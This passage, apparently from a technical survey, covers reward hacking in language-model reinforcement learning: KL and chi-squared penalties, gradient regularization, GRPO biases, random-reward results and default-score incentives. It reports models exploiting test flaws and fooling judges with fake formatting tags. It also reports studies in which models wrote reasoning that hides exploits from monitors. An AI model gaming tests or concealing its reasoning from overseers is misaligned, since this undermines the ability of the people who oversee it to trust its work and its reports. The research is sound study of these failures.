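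Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty equal to a multiple of the square root of χ². That square root is 1,000 in this example and in the other two rows of the table. Making the outputs rarer and more extreme therefore no longer reduces the penalty, so a large enough multiple removes the net gain.

They also prove a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference model's behaviour, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations. Then

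$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

The guarantee requires the proxy reward to have a finite standard deviation, so it does not cover the thickest tails. If the reference model exceeds *t* points with probability 1/*t*¹·⁵, the policy that exceeds a million points once in a thousand answers gains the same 1,000 points on average with a √χ² of only about 32. At higher thresholds, the √χ² needed for that gain falls towards zero, as KL did.

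Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to compare how often two policies reach each combination of state and action, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the actions they choose in the same state. This matters when an agent takes many actions in a row, because small differences in action can add up to very different states. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

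They tested these penalties in five settings where optimizing a proxy without a penalty lowers the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
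| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For the chatbot, almost all of the benefit comes from having any penalty. The difference between KL and χ² is 0.13, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, and the "true" reward was a larger reward model. In glucose control, the improvement comes mostly from comparing states. Only the grid world shows a large advantage for χ² itself. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty that compared only states scored −10.24, better than any version of χ². None of the experiments deliberately introduced heavy-tailed errors, so the case in which χ² should help most is supported only by calculation.

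### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Any penalty on distance from the reference model also discourages real improvement. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) drop the reference model and restrict the steepness of the reward instead. They argue that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a judging model might give full marks to a wrong answer with a particular arrangement of brackets and low marks to nearly the same answer without it. A good answer, by contrast, usually stays good after small changes in wording.

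*Gradient regularization* subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the training objective. If a change of 0.01 in one of the model's parameters raises the average reward by 0.5, the slope is 50 and its square is 2,500. If the same change raises it by 0.005, the slope is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. Training therefore tends to avoid parameter values where small changes alter the reward sharply, and to settle where the reward is high but changes gradually.

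Minimizing this penalty requires a measure of how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The program estimates this by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, computing the gradient again and dividing the difference by the size of the move. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which added little to the total time because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

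Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm instructions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A learned reward model scored the AlpacaFarm responses, and either an exact rule or a judging model scored the GSM8K answers. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and evaluator | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
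|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, exact rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judging model | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

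The KL penalty was useful where the evaluator was easy to fool. Without it, the accuracy of the larger model trained against a judge fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Models in these runs learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. When an exact rule did the scoring, there was much less to exploit, and the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. Gradient regularization did best in every comparison.

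The GSM8K results are firmer evidence than the AlpacaFarm results because correct answers don't depend on taste. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. All the trained models were small, and the mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that an evaluator could have a broad region of undeserved high scores. Gradient regularization would then lead the policy into that region, and the length of the gradient, which rose when the judge-trained models began to cheat, would not reveal the problem. A word that earns full marks anywhere in an answer, such as the triggers in the planted-error experiments, might create such a region.

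Other methods keep the KL penalty but apply it more selectively. Ackermann and colleagues also tried *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. On a summarization task, resets raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and lowering β alone did not match that result. On AlpacaFarm, though, resets did worse than an ordinary KL penalty for two of the three model sizes.

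He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, train image generators with the KL penalty on only about 10% of the images in each batch. The penalty alone can't identify which high scores are suspect, so they choose these images by comparing the reward used for training with two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the first but only 40% on average on the other two, its high score is probably due to an error. They found that penalizing only these images was enough to prevent reward hacking.

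### Pressure on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and developers or other models check it for signs of misconduct. A KL penalty usually covers every token, including the reasoning. In *Preliminary investigation* (June 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute investigated how this affects the reasoning.

Golechha and colleagues trained models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The test environment had three known flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers described these flaws in the instructions and asked the models not to use them, but only passing the tests earned a substantial reward, and the models learned to exploit the flaws anyway. A monitoring model then checked whether the reasoning matched the output. The researchers call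 reasoning *unfaithful* when it doesn't match the output, as when a model writes about solving the problem and then submits an exploit.

In three pairs of runs with Olmo-3-32b that differed only in the random seed and the penalty, the reasoning was consistently less faithful with a KL penalty than without one. In the single pair reported for Qwen-2.5-32b, the rate of unfaithful reasoning was already high without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it. The penalty was small, with a weight β of 0.02, and made up roughly 2–3% of the training loss. The runs used a GRPO-style estimate of the KL divergence, but the proposed explanation would apply equally to an exact calculation.

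According to that explanation, the reward depends only on the final program. If a model can write the exploit without first reasoning about it, the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, and the KL penalty is the main remaining influence on the reasoning. The reference model normally reasons about how to solve the problem, so the penalty pulls the trained model's reasoning back towards what looks like an honest attempt.

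Suppose, for example, that an exploit earns 4 points. Reasoning that discusses the exploit adds 40 nats of divergence, while reasoning that describes an ordinary attempt, followed by an unexpected exploit, adds 20. At β = 0.02, the penalties are 0.8 and 0.4 points, leaving totals of 3.2 and 3.6. The unfaithful version scores higher, although nobody has rewarded concealment and the model need not intend any. Consistent with this account, the divergence on reasoning tokens in the runs was much lower, relative to that on the program, when the reasoning was unfaithful than when it was faithful.

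Golechha and colleagues expect the opposite result if the model has to reason to find the exploit, because the reward then depends on the reasoning and should outweigh a small penalty. They did not train models in that condition, but they checked how often existing models need to reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always name the known exploits in several test environments without any written reasoning.

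Applying the KL penalty only to the final program, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithfulness. This supports the idea that penalizing the reasoning contributes to unfaithfulness, but if that were the only cause, the rate should have fallen further. The reference model is more likely to write an exploit after reasoning that plans one, so a penalty on the program alone should favour faithful reasoning. Something else must also contribute, which fits with Qwen's high rate of unfaithfulness without any penalty.

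Penalizing unfaithful reasoning directly worked better. When Golechha and colleagues deducted 0.5 points for reasoning that the monitoring model judged unfaithful, the reasoning became faithful, but the model kept exploiting the tests. In the example above, the deduction would lower the unfaithful total from 3.6 to 3.1, just below the faithful one. Golechha and colleagues are wary of this remedy because a model trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn to write reasoning that the monitor rates as faithful instead of reporting its reasoning accurately.

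On separate tests, the models that reasoned openly about their exploits showed significantly more misaligned behaviour than those with unfaithful reasoning. This held both without a KL penalty and with a KL penalty plus the reward for faithfulness, so the absence of the penalty can't be the whole cause. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons about cheating may learn it as a general tendency, while one that doesn't may only memorize a few tricks. The experiments do not establish this mechanism, but if it is correct, developers face a trade-off between having reasoning they can monitor and keeping misbehaviour from generalizing.

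Golechha and colleagues are unsure how much of this carries over to the training of commercial models. Their three exploits were easy and worked on every problem. Leading companies may filter such flaws out of their training environments, although Anthropic had found the same three exploits in its own production environments. Leading companies' models may also reason more faithfully to begin with. The companies don't say whether they use a KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues believe most open recipes for leading models include one or an equivalent, though some recent recipes leave it out. They conclude that a company claiming not to train its models' reasoning should also disclose any KL penalty applied to that reasoning.

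## Group averages, division by length and clipping

Training recipes that leave out the KL penalty still have safeguards inside the update itself, and GRPO has three. For each question, the program samples *G* answers with scores *r*₁, …, *r*_G and changes the policy to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\min\!\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

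The sums run over the answers *i* and the tokens *t* in each answer. *A*ᵢ is the advantage of answer *i* and *L*ᵢ is its length in tokens. The ratio *w* is a token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability when the program sampled the answer.

Subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates similar in size on easy and hard questions. Dividing by length prevents a long answer from dominating the update just because it has more tokens. Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy, by ignoring changes in *w* beyond a fraction ε, commonly 0.2. Each of these can also bias training in ways nobody intended. This bias comes mostly from how the updates are computed and not from scheming by the model, which need not represent any of these rules.

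### Why wrong answers grow longer

Every token in an answer gets the answer's advantage divided by its length. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, that is −0.01 per token at 100 tokens and −0.001 at 1,000, so both answers receive −1 in total. The correct update gives each token the full −1 whatever the answer's length, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Dividing by length has the same effect as penalising a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens a tenth as much as one of 100. A model that cannot solve a question therefore drifts towards longer wrong answers. Among right answers, training favours short ones.

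In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues used this to reinterpret a well-known result. The company DeepSeek had trained its model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with ordinary GRPO. Answer length at first rose along with the reward, but it kept rising after the reward began to level off.

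Their repair, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed, instead of by each answer's length. Answers then stopped growing out of control, and wrong answers on the test questions became much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. Because the repair changes two things at once, the comparison alone does not prove that length division caused the growth, but wrong answers shortened most, which suggests that it did.

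Dividing by answer length predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source programs they checked for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO takes its clipping, although the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where text is packed into blocks of equal length. Dividing by a constant length introduces no bias, but answers differ in length, so the same division biases training on them.

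In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) looked at which answers cause the growth in length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the number puzzle Countdown with GRPO and with simpler methods that raise the probability of right answers and, in one version, also lower that of wrong ones. When training included wrong answers, the model's wrong answers on test puzzles first got shorter, then substantially longer. When training used only right answers, right and wrong answers stayed about equally long. This links the growth to training on wrong answers, but does not separate the effect of dividing by length from other effects of penalizing wrong answers.

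The bias should be stronger when answers to the same question differ more in length, because their weights then differ more too. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) measured this spread in two small models in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. Early in training, the standard deviation of answer lengths within a question was 110% of the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 45% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger DeepSeek model's answers. With ordinary length division, Qwen's wrong answers became much longer than its right ones and its training was unstable, while the other model trained stably.

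DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. If a group contained only two answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, every token would have a weight of 1/1,100. Nohara and colleagues used this rule as a baseline when they tested a method meant to shorten answers by training only on the eight shortest out of sixteen. The answers became longer than the baseline's. They hypothesize that this happened because the longest wrong answers were left out of training and so received no penalty. The method had seemed to work early on only because the program logged the average length after discarding the longest answers.

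### How much the length bias matters

The evidence that the bias affects accuracy in ordinary GRPO is weak. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only its right answers or only its wrong ones. Switching to Dr. GRPO changed accuracy on two sets of competition problems by less than two points, mostly for the worse. These runs should have exaggerated the bias, because ordinary GRPO trains on both kinds of answer, and its pull towards short right answers partly offsets its pull towards long wrong ones. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO in full training of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Averaged over eight mathematics tests, GRPO scored 34.24% and Dr. GRPO 34.23%.

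Neither result contradicts Liu and colleagues, who reported similar accuracy with fewer tokens. Mu and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence about length. They cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, which should hurt a model more if it writes longer answers. On one competition set, the limit lowered the score of the model trained on wrong answers by 4.8 points and that of the model trained on right answers by 2.4. With Dr. GRPO, the scores fell by 4.2 and 2.6 points. The gap shrank from 2.4 points to 1.6, so training on wrong answers probably lengthens a model's output for other reasons as well.

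The division does more harm in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that right and wrong answers contribute about equally to an ordinary GRPO update, which keeps the bias small, though they did not measure this. GSPO's clipping removes many more tokens and, with common settings, more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, so the preference for short right answers prevails. An image-and-text model's answers grew shorter during training with GSPO, while the same model's answers grew longer with GRPO.

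Their repair multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. The average answer length rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The larger model's average score on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 68% to 80%. In this case the bias had hurt performance, and it acted in the opposite direction from the one Liu, Chen and colleagues had described.

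But longer answers are not always better. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with length penalties of different strengths, and the best version scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a penalty, the model used more than 12,000 tokens per answer and scored 19.5%.

### Dividing by the spread of scores

When every score is 0 or 1, the advantage depends only on how many answers in the group are right. Wang and colleagues write it as √(wrong/right) for a right answer and −√(right/wrong) for a wrong one. The values for groups of eight are as follows.

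| Right answers | Standard deviation | Before division: right / wrong | After division: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.38 / −2.65 |

The division triples the advantages when one or seven answers are right, but only doubles them when four are. Relative to a question the model solves half the time, one it nearly always fails or nearly always solves therefore gains about 50% in weight. Liu and colleagues call this the *difficulty bias*.

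If *p* is the model's chance of solving a question, then for large groups, training increases *p* when only the mean is subtracted, and 2 arcsin √*p* when the result is also divided by the standard deviation. In the second case, going from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

A developer might want a rare right answer to get a large advantage, since a rare success on a hard question may be the most useful answer in the batch, but it may also be luck. Suppose a model guesses at random on questions with four options. In 27% of groups of eight, exactly one guess will be right, and that guess gets an advantage of 2.65, more than twice what a right answer gets in a balanced group. Wang and colleagues call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing *spurious*.

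They propose giving every right answer the same advantage and sharing an equal and opposite total among the wrong ones. With this change, the 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on four tests where answers come from a small set, compared with 38.5% for GRPO. On four tests with open answers, the averages were 30.1% and 30.0%. The improvement may have little to do with lucky guesses, even though this pattern fits that explanation. DAPO, which normally keeps GRPO's formula for the advantage, averaged 42.8% on the first four tests.

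Wang and colleagues also point out that 56% of the questions in their training set have answers from a limited range, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100. Most of these ranges are too wide for random guesses to be right often. The hit rates they give for each kind of answer imply that a random guess would be right on about 1.5% of all the questions.

### Bias in the group average

A group's average, unlike a fixed number, depends on the answer it is subtracted from, because it includes that answer's score. In a group of eight, this shrinks every advantage to seven eighths of its proper size on average, before any division by the standard deviation. All advantages shrink equally, so the direction of the update stays the same.

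In January 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues proved in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that a larger error appears among only the groups with mixed scores. Those are the only groups that affect training, since every advantage is zero in a group with identical scores. Identical scores are common. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question in two popular datasets, all eight had the same score on 53% of the questions in one dataset and 73% in the other.

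Suppose the model solves a question 10% of the time. A mixed group of eight answers has at least one right answer, so its average is at least 12.5%, which is above the true rate. The table compares the average advantages from subtracting the group average with those from subtracting the true rate.

| | True rate subtracted | Group average, mixed groups only | Group average, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
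| Right answer | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Wrong answer | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.088 |

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, right answers to a hard question get too little credit and wrong answers get too much blame. On easy questions, the reverse happens. Yang and colleagues argue that, as a result, models learn too little from hard questions and too much from easy ones.

This conclusion goes further than the proof. Over all groups, both numbers in the table are seven eighths of the true values, and Yang and colleagues state that the group average is unbiased if one counts every group. Leaving out the groups with identical scores cannot point the expected update in the wrong direction, because those groups contributed nothing to it. The excess blame in mixed groups makes up for the missing blame when all eight answers are wrong. Yang and colleagues also report that giving hard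 questions extra weight improved results on five mathematics tests, but extra practice on hard questions could help whether or not the group average is biased.

### Why random rewards seemed to work

The longest dispute about these safeguards concerns clipping. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers.

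In the extreme case of random verifier error, the verifier scores answers by coin toss and its scores carry no signal, so the expected update should be zero. It stays zero after dividing by length or by the standard deviation, because a positive advantage is still exactly as likely as a negative one for every answer. Clipping can make the expected update nonzero, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through the case of a 20% limit.

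A token that starts at a probability of 50% can move freely between 40% and 60%. If several updates on the same batch have taken it above 60%, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below 40%, only a positive advantage has an effect, and it pushes the token up. On average, random rewards therefore return the token to where it started. A token that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so it is never corrected downward, but it is still corrected upward if it falls below 68%. Any token that starts above 83% likewise has only the upward correction, so random rewards should make it even more likely.

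Shao and colleagues explained the gain this way, but Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved in runs without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The improvement also does not seem to require a more concentrated policy, since the model's answers became more varied without clipping.

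They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. This is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero but the correction does not, so the smaller correction can still have the larger effect over many steps. The runs don't have this problem, and they are strong evidence against clipping as the cause of the gain.

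Clipping did matter for stability. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, was trained on random rewards without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, its updates grew out of control and its accuracy fell sharply.

### Memorized questions and unhelpful templates

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the truncated questions correctly. On a test published after the model's release, it completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

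This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500. Wu and colleagues tested whether memorization explains the gain by training the model on new arithmetic problems they generated, with five or ten steps. True rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Wu and colleagues think that memorization and clipping work together, because a model writes a memorized solution with high confidence, which puts its tokens in the range where clipping pushes their probabilities up. The improvements without clipping undermine that explanation, but not the finding that the model had memorized the questions.

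The arithmetic experiment also has a weakness, because long calculations differ from competition problems in more ways than being new. Wu and colleagues also found that the model's answers before and after training overlapped much more in wording on MATH-500 than on the arithmetic. But the overlap on MATH-500 was nearly as high after training with true rewards, so it is weak evidence about the effect of random rewards.

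Part of the gain may come from the *template*, the fixed text that a program puts around each question. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template its developers recommend and 69.0% with none. Removing the template thus raised the score by 18.4 points without any training, nearly as much as the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues also found that the apparent gains in training mostly brought the model up to the accuracy it already had without a template. Researchers who measure gains from the lower score can therefore mistake this recovered accuracy for new learning.

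### Whether strong models benefit more

Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. Random rewards improved the distilled Llama model, whereas Shao and colleagues had found that they made ordinary Llama models worse. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as the 7-billion-parameter version had, although it had probably seen the test questions too. When Chen and colleagues trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, the 7-billion-parameter model made no clear progress, while the distilled Llama and the stronger QwQ-32B improved.

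The smaller Qwen model's results show that having seen the questions is not enough. The Llama result is weaker evidence against memorization than it looks, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and the model that taught it show signs of having seen MATH-500. Model strength and exposure to the test therefore increase together in the most important comparison.

Their theory also doesn't explain a gain. It measures how much of the advantage that a perfect verifier would give right answers is lost when rewards are random. If 12 of 16 answers are right, a perfect verifier gives each an advantage of 0.25 (before dividing by the standard deviation), or 3 in total. Their formula puts the expected loss under random rewards at 12 × 4/16 = 3, so no advantage remains. The loss equals the total advantage for any other number of right answers too. They point out that a stronger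 model gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, which may help explain why such models are steadier, but not why they would improve.

The other explanations have the same gap. Memorized solutions and a bad template explain why the model's accuracy was easy to raise, but a coin toss contains no information about either. Clipping was the only proposed mechanism that would push the model consistently in one direction, and accuracy rose without it. Some of the effect may not be real. In a 2025 study discussed by Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers had run the evaluations.

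A clearer test would use new questions that the model already solves most of the time, asked without a template. Random rewards should still help on these if the gain depends on the model's strength, but not if it depends on memorized questions.

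## Default scores, priors and ratings that reward deliberate losing

The safeguards in the GRPO update all work on scores that the program already has, but evaluators also need rules for thin or missing evidence, such as a player with no games, a form with a blank field or an answer that ran out of space. They usually fill the gap with a plausible value. This gives anyone whose evidence would score below that value a reason to withhold it. The household robot, for example, could gain five points by covering its camera.

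### Ratings for newcomers

A *prior* is the estimate an evaluator holds before it has any results. *Shrinkage* blends the prior with the results as they come in. If a contestant has *n* results *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, each between 0 and 1, the estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i + k\mu_0}{n + k},$$

where μ₀ is the prior and *k* is the number of results it counts for. This limits the effect of luck. With μ₀ = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a newcomer who wins a single game gets (1 + 5)/11 = 0.55 instead of a perfect 1. The table gives the average estimate for a weak and a strong contestant under the same settings.

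| Results so far | True quality 0.3 | True quality 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 90 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

More evidence lowers the weak contestant's rating, so that contestant does best by competing rarely. After 90 results, the weak contestant can also gain 0.18 by starting again under a new name, while the strong one would lose 0.27. (The opening price of a prediction market is a default of the same sort, since it stands before anyone has traded.)

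If genuine newcomers average 0.5, a prior of 0.5 is a good estimate for them, but when new names are free, weak contestants can return as newcomers. If there is one returning contestant for every genuine newcomer, and the returning contestants average 0.3, the average across both groups falls to 0.4. A prior of 0.4 would then be accurate overall, but it would underrate genuine newcomers by 0.1 on average, and a contestant rated 0.32 would still gain by returning under a new name. That incentive disappears only when the prior is no higher than the lowest rating anyone holds.

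Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Many players meet at random, and one who cheats can return under a new name. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues", and Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium sustains much more cooperation. Honest newcomers therefore suffer because names are free. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers, but it would exclude those who gain little from taking part. They also described free pseudonyms that owners cannot replace, with encryption to keep the owners anonymous.

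### Missing results

Withholding a single result works in much the same way. Suppose five entrants have true scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the evaluator gives the overall average, 6, to anyone whose score is missing. The entrants with 2 and 4 gain by withholding. An evaluator who notices this will give missing scores a 3 instead, the average of those two. The entrant with 4 then does better by revealing. Only the entrant with 2 is left withholding, so the default falls to 2.

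Economists call this process *unravelling*. Paul Milgrom analysed it in 1981 for a seller who can prove a product's quality. If buyers assume the worst about anything the seller doesn't prove, the seller gains nothing by staying silent.

The argument requires that entrants can reveal their scores truthfully at no cost, and that the evaluator knows every entrant has one. If some scores go missing by accident, unravelling stops partway. Suppose there are 100 entrants at each of the five levels, and 20 at each level lose their scores by accident. The lost scores average 6. If all the other entrants with scores of 2 and 4 withhold them, the missing scores average 4.15, which is more than either group would get by revealing. A default of 4.15 is therefore stable, but entrants who lost their scores by accident receive 1.85 points too little on average.

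Organizers of forecasting tournaments must decide how to score questions that entrants skip. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose an entrant expects scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30 on four questions, and the organizers fill in skipped questions with the group's average of 0.15. By skipping the last two, the entrant improves their expected average from 0.175 to 0.1125 without making a better forecast. This makes the ranking a worse guide to who forecasts well, although abstaining might help the group's combined forecast.

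Some evaluators can remove the incentive by design. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) considers classifiers, programs that sort people into groups such as accepted and rejected applicants, when each person can hide some facts to get a better outcome. It describes every *truthful* classifier, under which nobody gains by hiding anything, and develops three methods that resist withholding. On real data sets, these methods outperformed standard ones that ignore withholding.

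Under a truthful classifier, revealing one more fact can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. This limits how a lender can use bad news. It could add 2 points for a clean repayment record, but could not score a bad record below a blank one. The paper also assumes that the classifier is built from complete and honest data, and leaves open what to do if people were already withholding facts when the data were collected.

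### Fixed scores for unfinished answers

Training programs cap the length of an answer, so a language model may run out of space before it writes its end token. If the reward model gives its score at that token, the unfinished answer has no score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, the "EOS trick" (EOS means end of sequence), in which the program gives every answer without an end token a fixed score of −1.

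Huang and colleagues used this rule when they reproduced an OpenAI experiment in which models summarized Reddit posts. They limited summaries to 53 tokens. The rule supplies a score where the reward model has no valid one, and it discourages summaries that run on. It also sets a floor, because individual summaries can score far below the rule's −1, even though Huang and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

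| Summary | Reward model's score | Score with the fixed −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the reward | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Human writer | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Model trained only on examples | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Untrained base model, cut off mid-sentence | −6.7 | −1 |

The base model's text repeats itself and never reaches a summary, but the fixed score of −1 would place it above the human's. If a model's finished summaries would average below −1, it would score higher by not finishing. If they score either 2.9 or −3.4, finishing gives a higher average score only when the chance of getting 2.9 is above 38%.

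Huang and colleagues did not find models exploiting this rule. Their final models learned to end their summaries, and training raised the scores of finished summaries. The rule is therefore most likely to cause trouble early in training or on tasks where even good attempts score badly.

Hugging Face now recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from an unfinished answer's score instead of replacing the score. With a penalty of 1, the base model's text would get −7.7, so leaving an answer unfinished would no longer guarantee a minimum score. But the reward model was trained only on the score at the end token, so it never learned to score answers that lack one. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the scores at other tokens were almost always negative, which makes subtraction safer but does not make those scores meaningful.

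### Ignoring answers that run out of space

A verifier that marks answers right or wrong normally scores a truncated answer 0, like any wrong answer. That can penalize sound reasoning for its length alone. Some training recipes therefore exclude truncated answers from the update, a practice called *overlong filtering* or truncation masking.

When the program ignores a truncated answer, that answer gets an advantage of 0, the same as an average answer. In a group of eight with two right answers, three wrong ones and three truncated ones, the average score is 0.25. Before division by the standard deviation, the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The truncated ones would also get −0.25 if the program counted them. Being cut off is therefore better than finishing with a wrong answer, just as withholding a poor score is better than revealing it.

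Ignoring truncated answers does not directly reward long answers, but it weakens the pressure against them. Suppose 20% of the answers to a question are truncated, and right, wrong and truncated answers count as three separate choices. Ignoring the truncated ones cuts the average pressure against them to a fifth of its usual strength and makes the pressure against finished wrong answers 20% stronger.

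Whether ignoring truncated answers does more harm than good seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, raising the limit from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens over four stages. At 8,000 tokens, about 30% of answers exceeded the limit, and ignoring them helped notably. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and nearly vanished at 24,000. At 32,000, penalizing truncated answers worked better. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after the last stage, under two limits on answer length during testing.

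| Test | Ignored, 32,000 | Penalized, 32,000 | Ignored, 64,000 | Penalized, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

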